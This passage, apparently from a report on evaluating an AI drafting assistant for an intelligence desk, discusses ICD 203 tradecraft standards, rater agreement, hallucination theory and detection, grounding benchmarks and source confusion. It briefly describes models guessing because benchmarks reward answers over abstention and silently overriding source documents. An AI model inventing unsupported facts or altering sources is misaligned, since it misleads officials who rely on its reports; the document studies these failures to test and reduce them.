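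| 4. Alternatives | The judgement changes when the evidence favours another explanation | Testers alter the reports and run the assistant again | The judgement stays the same and only the paragraph on alternatives changes |
| 5. Relevance | The page answers the question the official has to decide | Officials' requests, compared with the pages they received | A history of the ship, when the question was whether to inspect it |
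| 6. Argument | The judgement follows from the statements, and contrary reports appear | Reviewers try to reach the judgement from the statements alone | The page omits a report that the ship has unloaded its cargo |
| 7. Consistency | The page explains any change from the desk's last judgement | Comparison with earlier products | The assistant has no access to the earlier products |
| 8. Accuracy | Judgements prove right at least as often as those the desk writes unaided | A record of judgements and later inspections | Ports inspect only the ships that the pages flag |
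| 9. Visuals | Maps and charts show only what the reports contain | Software compares plotted positions with the tracking data | A smooth line drawn across the gap in the tracking signal |

Each claim still needs a limit, such as at most one unsupported statement in 100. The limits will differ, because a badly drawn map does less harm than an informant's rumour presented as fact.

### What a reader can check

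An official who has only the finished page can see whether it cites and describes its sources, and whether it states a likelihood with reasons. A colleague who also has the forty reports can check whether the citations and descriptions are right, whether any inferences appear as facts, and whether the argument leaves out anything important in those reports. To judge relevance and consistency, the colleague also needs the official's original question and the desk's earlier products.

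Reading the assistant's report cannot establish that it considered alternatives. A model can write a paragraph about other explanations after it has reached a judgement, and that paragraph will look the same as one that influenced the result. Human analysts can do this too, but the agency can test a model in a way that would not work on a person. It can add a port record showing that the crates hold bicycle parts, run the assistant again, and check whether the judgement changes. It can then repeat the test with dozens of other changes to the evidence, each time starting from a copy of the assistant that has no memory of earlier runs.

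Accuracy has to be checked against later events. If inspectors find no controlled parts, the 70 per cent judgement may still have been sound, since about three in ten such judgements should turn out wrong. Only a long record can show whether the probabilities are accurate, and that record will be biased if ports inspect only the ships that the assistant's pages flag, because the desk won't learn about the ships it wrongly cleared. ICD 203 requires analysts to make the most accurate judgement possible *on the information available*, so they can meet the standard and still be wrong.

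ODNI's evaluators appear to avoid this problem. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes their unpublished rating scale in some detail. Evaluators rate a product from poor (0) to excellent (3) on eight of the standards. For accuracy, the levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how an analyst expresses a judgement. A product can therefore get the top rating for accuracy before anyone knows whether it was right.

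### Scoring AI systems on the nine standards

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) adapted this kind of rating to software in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*. Their scorecard, MAST, gives an AI system 0 to 3 points on each of the nine standards. They illustrated it by scoring three existing tools, using earlier published work on each tool rather than new tests. A tool that links chat messages to video got 0 for alternatives, which they considered acceptable because its users have no time to weigh options. WATCHMAN, a platform for searching and combining many kinds of intelligence, got 3 points on seven standards and 2 on the other two.

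The reasons given for these scores are thin. WATCHMAN earned its 3 for alternatives because it "provides top 20 assessments", and its 2 for accuracy because it produces some narratives from several kinds of sources. Neither reason includes a count of how often the tool was right. The scorecard works well for guiding discussions between buyers and developers, one of the uses Blasch and colleagues intended. An assurance case would need the evidence behind each score, so its author might as well cite that evidence directly.

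Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested what happens when designers aim for high scores. They built two versions of a tool that summarises documents for intelligence analysts. The high-scoring version gave users the original documents, background on the system and measures of uncertainty, while the other had only what the task required. Twenty-three analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one version to search news reports from a fictional city for a terrorist plot, then wrote a 250-word report on it. Several of the documents were red herrings.

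The analysts could tell the versions apart, giving the richer one an average total of 27.8 on a scale from 9 to 36 and the basic one 19.9. But those who used the richer version wrote slightly worse reports, averaging 2.8 out of 5 against 3.3, though the difference could easily be chance in so small a group. They still rated their version much higher for accuracy, at 3.2 out of 4 against 1.9 for the basic one.

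A parallel experiment with 146 airport security officers and a face-matching tool had a similar result. The officers rated the richer version higher on all nine standards, but they were right 77 per cent of the time with it and 75 per cent with the basic one, which is not a significant difference. In both experiments, people who gave a tool higher scorecard ratings also tended to trust it more. The summariser used an early language model, and a current one would do the task far better, but features that show good tradecraft can still make people trust a tool more without improving their work. An agency that takes a high score as evidence of reliability could end up with analysts who check less.

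*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns the scorecard into a design method in which a team sets a target score for each standard and then looks for features that would reach it. An earlier step is more useful for an assurance case. Before setting any scores, the team defines what output is acceptable, how many errors it can permit in a given period, and what would follow from a failure.

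### Whether trained raters agree

All these ratings rest on the assumption that two people who apply the standards to the same product will reach similar results. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this in their 2018 paper with a simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London read the scale for about half an hour and then rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students rating each report. Agreement was 0.294 on a measure from 0 to 1 that shows roughly how much of the variation in scores comes from the reports rather than the raters. Another 36 students first practised in small groups for 45 minutes, and agreement among three raters rose to 0.612. The comparison probably overstates the effect of training, because the second group rated only the 13 reports on which the first had agreed least, and agreement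 on the worst cases tends to improve when they are rated again, even without training.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) ran a larger test in Melbourne, described in *Better Together*. They recruited 15 people who had, or were studying for, advanced degrees in the humanities and knew how to mark essays. After two hours of training, each person rated the same 64 reports over four working days. The raters used eight of the nine standards, leaving out consistency with earlier products because the problems were invented and had none.

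| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 (poor) |
| 2 | 0.498 (fair) |
| 3 | 0.608 (good) |
| 15 | 0.897 (excellent) |

With one rater, nearly two-thirds of the variation in scores was unrelated to the quality of the reports. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. They found that dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three raters to 0.759, almost as much as adding three more raters would have.

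These raters were not intelligence officers, and the reports contained everything needed to solve the problems. Experienced evaluators might agree more, but real products are harder to judge. Under ODNI's procedure, unlike in the studies, two raters discuss the product and agree on a joint rating, which a third person then checks. Van Gelder, whose research group took part in the studies, points out that nobody outside the agencies knows how well this works.

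Adding raters averages out differences between individuals, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all make. The Melbourne raters described such a mistake when they complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the scale rewarded writers for adding headings and separating information, even when they did it badly. Another said that a report could score very well without answering the question. This is a particular problem with language models, because they can easily produce the outward signs of good tradecraft. A model told to follow ICD 203 will readily add headings for assumptions and alternatives to every page, and a tired rater may give it points for them.

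The agency should therefore be careful with a claim such as "pages written with the assistant score at least as well as pages written without it". If one supervisor does the scoring, the scores may reflect that supervisor's judgment more than the assistant's effect. A fairer comparison would need three or more raters who do not know which pages the assistant helped to write. Even then, it would show only that the pages look as good to trained readers.

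Narrower claims avoid part of this problem. People probably agree more often on whether report 17 supports one sentence than on whether a whole page is "good" at sourcing, though the agency should have two analysts check the same sample and measure how often they agree. Van Gelder also warns that when ratings are added up, a product with terrible logic can still get a high total if everything else is excellent. Narrow claims prevent this error because, in an assurance case, a strong result on visuals cannot make up for a failed claim about sources.

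Even perfect agreement would not settle the most important question, which is whether meeting the standards makes judgements more accurate. The case for ICD 203 assumes that products that meet the standards are better reasoned, and that better reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The 2018 study offers some support for the first assumption, since the trained students' scores came closer to those of experienced assessors, but it did not test the second. In the Melbourne study, ratings for accuracy had little relation to ratings on the other standards. An agency should not infer from an assistant's good tradecraft that its judgements will be accurate.

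### Proposals to update the standards

Several writers want ODNI to revise ICD 203 for AI. McMahon proposes a passage requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The passage would settle who is responsible, but it is hard to test, because the written analysis looks the same whether the analyst reached the judgement independently or adopted the model's. The agency could make it testable by having analysts write down a provisional judgement before they see the model's.

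An undated opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes more technical rules. Analysts, who must already describe their sources and methods, would also record the data given to the AI, the prompts they used and why they chose a particular model. Dashboards and other visual products would also have to meet standards, since a polished image can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The article argues that AI can help with the analysis of alternatives, because it can test many competing explanations that an analyst would never have time for.

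The nine standards should arguably stay as they are, because they describe what a reader needs from an analytic product, whoever or whatever drafted it. Detailed rules about prompts and models could also be out of date within months, while ODNI took eight years to replace the first version of ICD 203. Records of prompts and model versions are still essential for investigating errors and repeating tests, but they fit better in each agency's assurance case, which the agency can update whenever it changes the assistant.

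Other proposed reforms do not concern AI but would help with it. Marcoci and colleagues want each standard to cover a single issue, so that a rater no longer has to give one score to a product that describes its sources well and its methods badly. Van Gelder suggests that evaluators could start from full marks and deduct points for specific faults, instead of awarding points for good qualities. This would often take less work. It would also be more useful to the assurance case than a score alone, because each deduction would correspond to a fault on a particular page, which the author could add to the case as a defeater.

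## Statements the sources do not support

The fault an evaluator can identify most precisely on the maritime desk's page is a statement that none of the forty reports supports. Researchers usually call this a hallucination, but many people use the word for any false statement, and a page can contain false statements even when the assistant has made no mistake.

### False, unsupported or incomplete

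Suppose that in report 17 a port agent lies, claiming that a container of kitchen tiles holds ring magnets. If the assistant writes "a port agent said that the container holds ring magnets", the summary is faithful to report 17, even though it repeats the agent's false claim. If the assistant writes that the container holds tiles, and no report mentions tiles, the statement is true but unsupported. It should not count in the assistant's favor, because a system that adds unsupported facts will add false ones in other summaries.

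A page can also mislead by leaving out a fact. Suppose that, according to report 31, the same agent has lied twice before. If the assistant omits this, every statement on the page still matches its source, but the official will probably believe the agent. Most omissions are harmless. An omission counts as an error only when the missing fact would change how the reader understands the rest of the page.

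Only evidence from outside the forty reports would reveal the agent's lie about the magnets. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) likewise separate accuracy about a supplied document from accuracy about the world, and note that a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

In intelligence work, an assistant that corrected the agent's lie without being asked would do harm, because the lie is itself information. It may show that the agent is unreliable, or that someone wants the desk to believe in the magnets. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines how models silently override a document, and attributes this to alignment training, the later stage of training that is meant to make models behave well. The researchers asked models for one-sentence summaries, in one version with the instruction to report only what the document states, and compared each output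 with the document rather than with the truth. The desk could run a similar test by planting a harmless falsehood in a set of old reports and checking whether the assistant reports it unchanged.

Unsupported statements are hardest to spot when they result from lost caveats. For example, a report might read "a dock worker told the agent that the crates may have held ring magnets in March", while the assistant's page reads "the crates hold ring magnets". Almost every word on the page comes from the report, but the assistant has left out the dock worker, turned "may have" into a fact and moved March to the present. The shortened sentence is an unsupported statement as well as an omission, because it asserts something that the report does not.

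### Why models produce them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation of hallucination, with one part for each main stage of training. They prove that the first stage, next-word prediction, creates errors even if the training text contains none.

Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. For the judging task they mix valid statements and random errors in equal shares. They turn the model into a judge with a simple rule, which is to accept a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Every misjudgement then has a cost in writing. If the judge accepts an error, the model must write that error with more than the threshold probability. If it rejects a valid statement, the model writes that statement too rarely, and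 the missing probability goes elsewhere, mostly to errors because there are so many of them. Adding up the two costs gives

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between how often the model's own text and real text score above the threshold. Both corrections are small when errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities fit the training text well.

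The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage. They use the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how many facts the model has never seen.

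Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, but it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

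Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than t sure. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 85 per cent sure would lose half a point on average by answering. They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced the errors of all four models, but also the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

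The theory of one-off facts better explains errors in summaries when the answer is missing from the reports than when the model garbles an answer that is there. If none of the forty reports names the buyer of the cargo, the model is in the same position as with the stranger's birthday, and its training may have taught it to supply a plausible company. Kalai and colleagues attribute some garbled answers to a model that is poor at the task. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and found the single D. A better model is therefore likely to misread fewer reports, but it may still make up missing details if its developers trained it to guess.

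The maritime desk should therefore change how it scores its own tests. The assistant should earn credit for answering "The reports do not name the buyer" when that is true, and should lose more points for inventing a buyer than for leaving the answer blank. The desk also has to count the times the assistant misses a buyer who is named in the reports, or the scoring will reward it for not answering.

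### Checking a page one statement at a time

Most current checking methods split the output into single statements and compare each with the sources. An example from the page is the sentence "The ship loaded ring magnets at its second port on 3 March and sailed the next day."

The checker first splits the sentence into separate claims about the cargo, the port, the loading date and the departure. If it judged the whole sentence at once, it might miss one wrong detail among three correct ones. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes HallDetect, a system that copies claims word for word because a model that paraphrases them may correct an error before it is checked. Its splitting step runs on small models on ordinary computers, which would suit an agency that can't send its reports to an outside service. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical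 Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a splitting model that receives only the answer, so the sources cannot influence how it words the claims. The model must also keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may", because removing a "may" changes the claim.

Next, the checker looks for the relevant passage. The system in *Retromorphic Testing* cuts the sources into overlapping chunks and scans them for anything that supports or conflicts with the claim. It then checks the claim again against the full text, using the first result only as a hint. This second check can catch a correction that appears two pages after the supporting paragraph.

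The checker then tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a strict version, in which a sentence passes only if the source directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and doubtful cases fail. If the passage reads "the crates may have held ring magnets", the claim that the ship loaded ring magnets fails. The test does not catch a page that turns a firm report into a tentative one, because "the crates may hold magnets" follows from "the crates hold magnets".

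Finally, the system has to act on the result. *Retromorphic Testing* flags the whole answer if a single claim fails. On the maritime desk, the assistant could delete the claim, replace it with "the reports do not say", or mark it for the analyst. Deleting it automatically is risky, because the checker may be wrong and the claim may be the most important one in the answer.

Whether a checker is usable depends on how often it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared human annotators with one of their automatic judges, which looks for contradictions in answers about images. The judge found 78 per cent of the contradictions the annotators had marked, and 63 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that more than a quarter of the test cases contained a contradiction. Suppose the maritime desk used a checker with the same detection and false alarm rates, but only one statement in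 100 was unsupported. Out of 1,000 statements, it would catch about 8 of the 10 unsupported ones and raise about 175 false alarms. An analyst would see four or five flags on every page, and about one in 23 would be correct. Checking text against text may be easier than checking it against images, but the desk should measure false alarms on its own pages before relying on any checker.

Researchers at Vectara, a document search company, found similar limits in the detector behind their public ranking of models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces their replacement, FaithJudge, in which a language model judges new output using examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. The desk could build a similar collection from its own corrected pages.

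The error rate also depends on how the checker splits the text into statements. One unsupported statement on a page of 25 statements is an error rate of 4 per cent, but if the checker splits the page into 50 smaller statements and one is unsupported, the rate is 2 per cent, even though the text is the same. An assurance case that sets a limit of one unsupported statement in 100 has to specify what counts as one statement.

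### Semantic entropy and its successors

Another approach checks the model's own answers for signs of guessing and needs no sources. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the best-known method, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The software asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Port A" and "it loaded at Port A" count as one. The software then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers name the same port, the entropy is 0. If six name one port and four another, it is about 0.67, and if they name ten different ports, it is about 2.3. High entropy suggests that the model is making something up. Some versions calculate the shares by counting answers, while the implementation in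 *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the method catches only confabulations, which are arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. If the model misreads an ambiguous manifest the same way every time, or drops the same "may" in all ten attempts, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. Conversely, if two of the forty reports name different ports, the model may alternate between them, and the entropy will be high even though a report supports each answer.

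Later methods mainly aim to reduce the computation the signal needs or apply it to longer text. *Capability Self-Assessment* describes probes, small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity without sampling many answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a method that checks for invented entities, such as names, while the model is still writing. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, so an agency that rents a closed model can't add them itself. SeSE, another later method, also works on closed models.

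Since the maritime desk has the reports, it should rely mainly on checking whether they entail each statement. Repeated answers are most useful as a low-effort warning about the 70 per cent judgement or about questions that the reports leave open. They cannot show that the reports support a statement, because even identical answers all come from the same model.

### Inference across reports, and omission

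Analysts often need statements that follow from several reports together. Suppose report 8 places the ship at its second port from Monday to Wednesday, and according to report 22 the port's only heavy crane was broken all week. Only together do the reports support the statement that the ship probably did not load heavy machinery there. A checker that compares the statement with one passage at a time will reject it, while one that accepts looser connections will accept it along with inferences that merely sound reasonable. The desk can avoid part of this problem by having the assistant write the two facts as separate statements, each with a reference, and label the conclusion as an inference. The checker can then verify the facts and leave the conclusion to the analyst.

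Earlier models seldom made inferences by connecting reports. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested several models, including GPT-4, on three exercises used to train analysts. One had 41 reports, 16 of them irrelevant, and its plot included a container ship with a dangerous cargo. The models summarised well and described the people and places in the reports, but never suggested that the ship might be dangerous. Brief trials of o1, an early reasoning model, went substantially better, and today's models are far stronger again. This progress makes checking harder, because a model that connects reports produces more statements that no single passage can confirm than a model that only repeats its sources.

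Checking the page's statements cannot reveal what the page omits. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) instead extracts claims from the source and tests whether the summary supports each one. The result depends heavily on which model extracts the claims. GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims per article, and up to 72, while Gemma-27b found 14. At those rates, the forty reports would contain about 560 to 900 claims, and the method would count at least 95 per cent of them as omitted even from a perfect page of 25 statements.

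A useful check for omissions therefore needs a shorter list. Before seeing any output, the desk could write down the facts that would change the official's decision, such as whether the cargo is still aboard, who is buying it, and whether a source has lied before. Testers could then put one of these facts in only one of forty reports and count how often the output includes it.

An older study suggests that omissions deserve this attention. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-4 that wrote situation reports from news about the war in Ukraine. An expert analyst edited 94 of its summaries to meet professional standards, leaving 15 per cent unchanged. More than half of the rest lacked important information, while 18.6 per cent contained inaccuracies. The analyst added far more text than they removed. Reddy and colleagues suggest seeing the gaps as a sign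 of caution. That is fair for a first draft that an expert will expand, but not for a page that an official reads in place of the underlying reports.

### How often current models do it

The FACTS Grounding benchmark from Google DeepMind tests whether long answers rely only on a supplied document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), its original version had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). Half of the examples are private so developers cannot train on them. Three language models judged whether each answer met the request and was supported by the document. The test left out tasks that need complex reasoning, so it covers little of the inference across reports described above.

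Cheng and colleagues used a second version with improved judges in December 2025. The table gives scores for some of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Grounding score (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | ±3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 |

Even the best model failed on about a quarter of the examples. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest overall score in the suite because it was much better at recalling facts and searching the web. An agency that chose its model by overall score would therefore have picked one that was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at the desk's actual task.

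Developers have since replaced most of these models, and some later results are much higher. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* published scores from a test with 204 questions about a measurement that does not appear in a very long document, where the right response is to recognise that it is missing. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100 per cent, GPT-5.5 averaged 98.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4. The best models can evidently avoid inventing evidence when a question has no answer. But the test covers only this fault, and a model could pass it and still drop a "may" from a sentence it had found.

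Summaries for non-experts are harder to get right. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised clinical trials for several audiences, and annotators rated 51 summaries against the trial records from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The models averaged 2.73 for handling statistics, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Summaries for patients tended to score slightly lower, perhaps because plain language requires more paraphrasing. The official who reads the maritime page is not a shipping expert either, so the desk should test the assistant on pages written for officials, even if the assistant already does well on notes for analysts.

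Vectara has also made its ranking harder. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes a test on more than 7,700 unpublished articles of 50 to 24,000 words. An automatic detector scores the results. The range of lengths suits the desk's purpose, but each test uses only one article, while the desk has forty reports that partly contradict each other.

### From one statement to a whole page

At the limit of one unsupported statement in 100, about 22 per cent of pages with 25 statements would contain at least one unsupported statement. This assumes that each statement has a 1 per cent chance of being unsupported and that errors are independent, so the probability that a page has none is 0.99^25, or about 78 per cent.

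| Unsupported statements | Pages of 25 statements with at least one |
|---|---|
| 2% (1 in 50) | 40% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 22% |
| 0.4% (1 in 250) | 10% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2.5% |
| 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 1% |

The desk would need an error rate of about 0.04 per cent per statement, one twenty-fifth of its present limit, to reduce the share of faulty pages to 1 per cent. A checker would have to catch 96 per cent of the errors to make up the difference. One that caught 78 per cent, like the judge of image answers, would leave about 5 per cent of pages with an error.

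By the same arithmetic, if the answers in FACTS Grounding had 25 statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2 per cent would correspond to an error rate of about 1.2 per cent per statement, and GPT-5.1's score of 50 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. These are only rough equivalents, because the real answers vary in length and some may have failed because they did not meet the request. Still, a model that gets about 99 statements in 100 right can produce a faulty answer about a quarter of the time.

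Errors are rarely independent, though. If the assistant confuses the ship with another of the same name in its second sentence, its later statements about the owner, route and cargo may all be about the wrong ship. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) is about how early hallucinations lead to further ones, which, according to its title, happens faster in bigger models. A bad translation or a failed document search can also cause errors in several statements.

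Clustering lowers the number of faulty pages but makes each of them worse. At a 1 per cent rate, 100 pages contain 25 unsupported statements on average. If these always came in groups of five, only 5 of the 100 pages would be affected, and if they filled whole pages, only one would. A page with five unsupported statements could be more dangerous than a page with one, because five statements about the wrong ship make a coherent story. The desk should therefore test whole pages. Sampling single statements from many pages would show the average rate, but not whether one page in four has a small error or one in 100 is entirely wrong.

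The statements also differ in importance. A wrong date for a port call in January may not matter, but a wrong answer about whether the cargo is still aboard could send inspectors to an empty ship. If three of the 25 statements would change the official's decision, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one of them is unsupported is about 3 per cent, again assuming independence. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the desk needs an error rate of one in 300 for those three statements, which is far easier to achieve than one in 2,500 for all 25. The desk could have an analyst check the three against the reports every time and leave most of the rest to software.

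The assurance case could therefore set a strict error limit for statements that bear on the decision and a looser one for the others. The desk would have to use the official's question to identify the decisive statements before seeing the assistant's errors. Otherwise, it could class every error as minor. It would also have to measure the error rate for decisive statements separately. An average over all 25 statements would not show that rate, because names, dates and tonnages that appear in several port records are probably easier to get right than a hedged remark about the cargo in one intercepted call.

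## Confusion about which source said what

Readers of intelligence weigh a claim by who made it, how that person could know, and what that person stood to gain. A port's cargo log and a hedged remark in an intercepted call may both mention ring magnets, but they don't deserve the same weight. An official has good reason to ask for an inspection if a customs officer opened the crates and found magnets, but might wait for better evidence if the report comes from a rival shipping company that never saw the crates and would profit from a delay. An AI summary that mixes up these sources can lead a maritime analyst to treat gossip as evidence, which is a more serious error than confusing two diners in a summary of restaurant reviews.

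Source confusion means crediting a statement to the wrong source, merging sources, or treating repeated reports as independent. It can occur even when every statement on a page appears somewhere in the forty reports, so a checker that compares each statement with the whole set will miss it.

### Describing and grading sources

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires numbered endnotes in the products it covers. The analyst adds a note whenever the text names a source or a judgement depends on one. Each note identifies the document, its date and the organisation it came from, and should cite the most original source that is fit for use. If a news article repeats a port's announcement, the analyst should cite the announcement.

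The analyst also writes a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible. It may cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and the chance that an adversary planted it. For intelligence reports, the analyst has to take the descriptor from the original report and explain any substantial change. This rule suits an assistant because software can copy the descriptor word for word. A model that wrote its own descriptor might change "a source with indirect access" to "a well-placed source".

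ICD 206 also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a group, including which ones matter most to the key judgements and which corroborate or contradict each other. In an emergency, an agency can send out a product without its sourcing and add the sourcing within 30 days, but by then the ship would be several ports away. The desk should not extend this exception to the assistant, which can produce the references along with the page.

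Many NATO forces and police services use a letter to grade the source and a number to grade the particular piece of information, instead of describing them in prose.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other, independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
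| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An unlikely story from a usually reliable agent gets B5. F means that nobody knows the source well enough to judge, so an assistant that reads the letters as a ranking will trust a known liar (E) more than a newcomer (F). The best grade for a story, 1, requires independent confirmation, but a rumour that comes back by three routes can seem independently confirmed and earn it.

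In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for public information, commercial data and material produced with AI. Federal News Network reported that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and that it tells agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. According to a guide by Pangea Research, when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. The guide also says the standard treats AI tools as sources, which analysts must cite in enough detail for a reader to judge the output. Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that the purpose is to let analysts who use a machine's judgements cite how it reached them.

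The standard's own example shows how little such a citation may reveal. Mason quotes it in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the software company Babel Street. The example names an invented chatbot and reproduces the analyst's prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can see what the analyst requested, but not whether the chatbot consulted National Geographic.

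Treating the assistant as a source is also risky on the maritime desk. All its information about the cargo comes from the forty reports, so the written assessment should list it as a tool, with its version and instructions, and never as a forty-first source for the claim that the cargo is ring magnets.

### How sources get mixed up

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to collect many examples of source confusion for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and checked the answers against the cited sources.

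The simplest mistake is to credit a correct fact to the wrong source. Suppose the port's log, report 9, records that the ship docked on 3 March, and the assistant gives that date but credits an anonymous blog. The official may then doubt a well-supported fact. If the date came from the blog and the assistant credited the log, the official would trust a poorly supported claim. In the EBU study, ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

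A citation may also lead to a report on the right subject that does not support the statement. The page might claim that the ship switched off its tracking signal and cite a report that mentions only its departure. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". An entailment check catches them if it compares the statement with only the cited report, not all forty.

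Errors that merge two sources are harder to spot. For example, if a dock worker reports crates marked "machine parts" and a clerk at another port reports crates bound for a military buyer, the assistant might write that "port sources saw machine parts bound for a military buyer", which neither of them said. ChatGPT made a similar error with Justin Trudeau, who had called US tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT produced the direct quotation "stupid trade war", apparently by combining his words with theirs.

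A model can also present knowledge from its training as if it came from a report. It may have learnt years ago that a company owned the ship, and attribute this to port records that don't list an owner. The company may since have sold the ship. In May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope and cited the Wikipedia page about Yle. That answer most likely came from its training data. The desk can test for this by replacing the owner's name in old reports with an invented one. If the model still writes the real name, the name did not come from the reports.

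A model can also report a source's belief as fact, so that "The agent believes the buyer is a front for the military" becomes "the buyer is a front for the military". *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about what people know and believe. When a user stated a false belief and asked whether they held it, many models corrected the belief instead of acknowledging it, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on true beliefs to 64.4 per cent on false ones. The newer models were right about 95 per cent of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, which is the usual case in an intelligence report. This is encouraging, but the questions were short and covered one belief each, so they did not test whether a model can keep a dozen people's beliefs apart on one page.

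Finally, old information can pass for new. Report 22 may be dated June but repeat a cargo list from March. Copilot answered a question about bird flu with the claim that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. ICD 206 requires a descriptor when information is much older than the document that contains it.

The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, shows how serious stale information can be. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the building as a naval facility. The military was using a language model in its targeting system at the time, but the reported failure was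 in the databases. A model could have cited the target database accurately and still been wrong about the building.

### Three reports or one

An assistant that counts repeated reports as independent distorts the judgement as well as the references. This error is called circular reporting, and its effect is easy to calculate.

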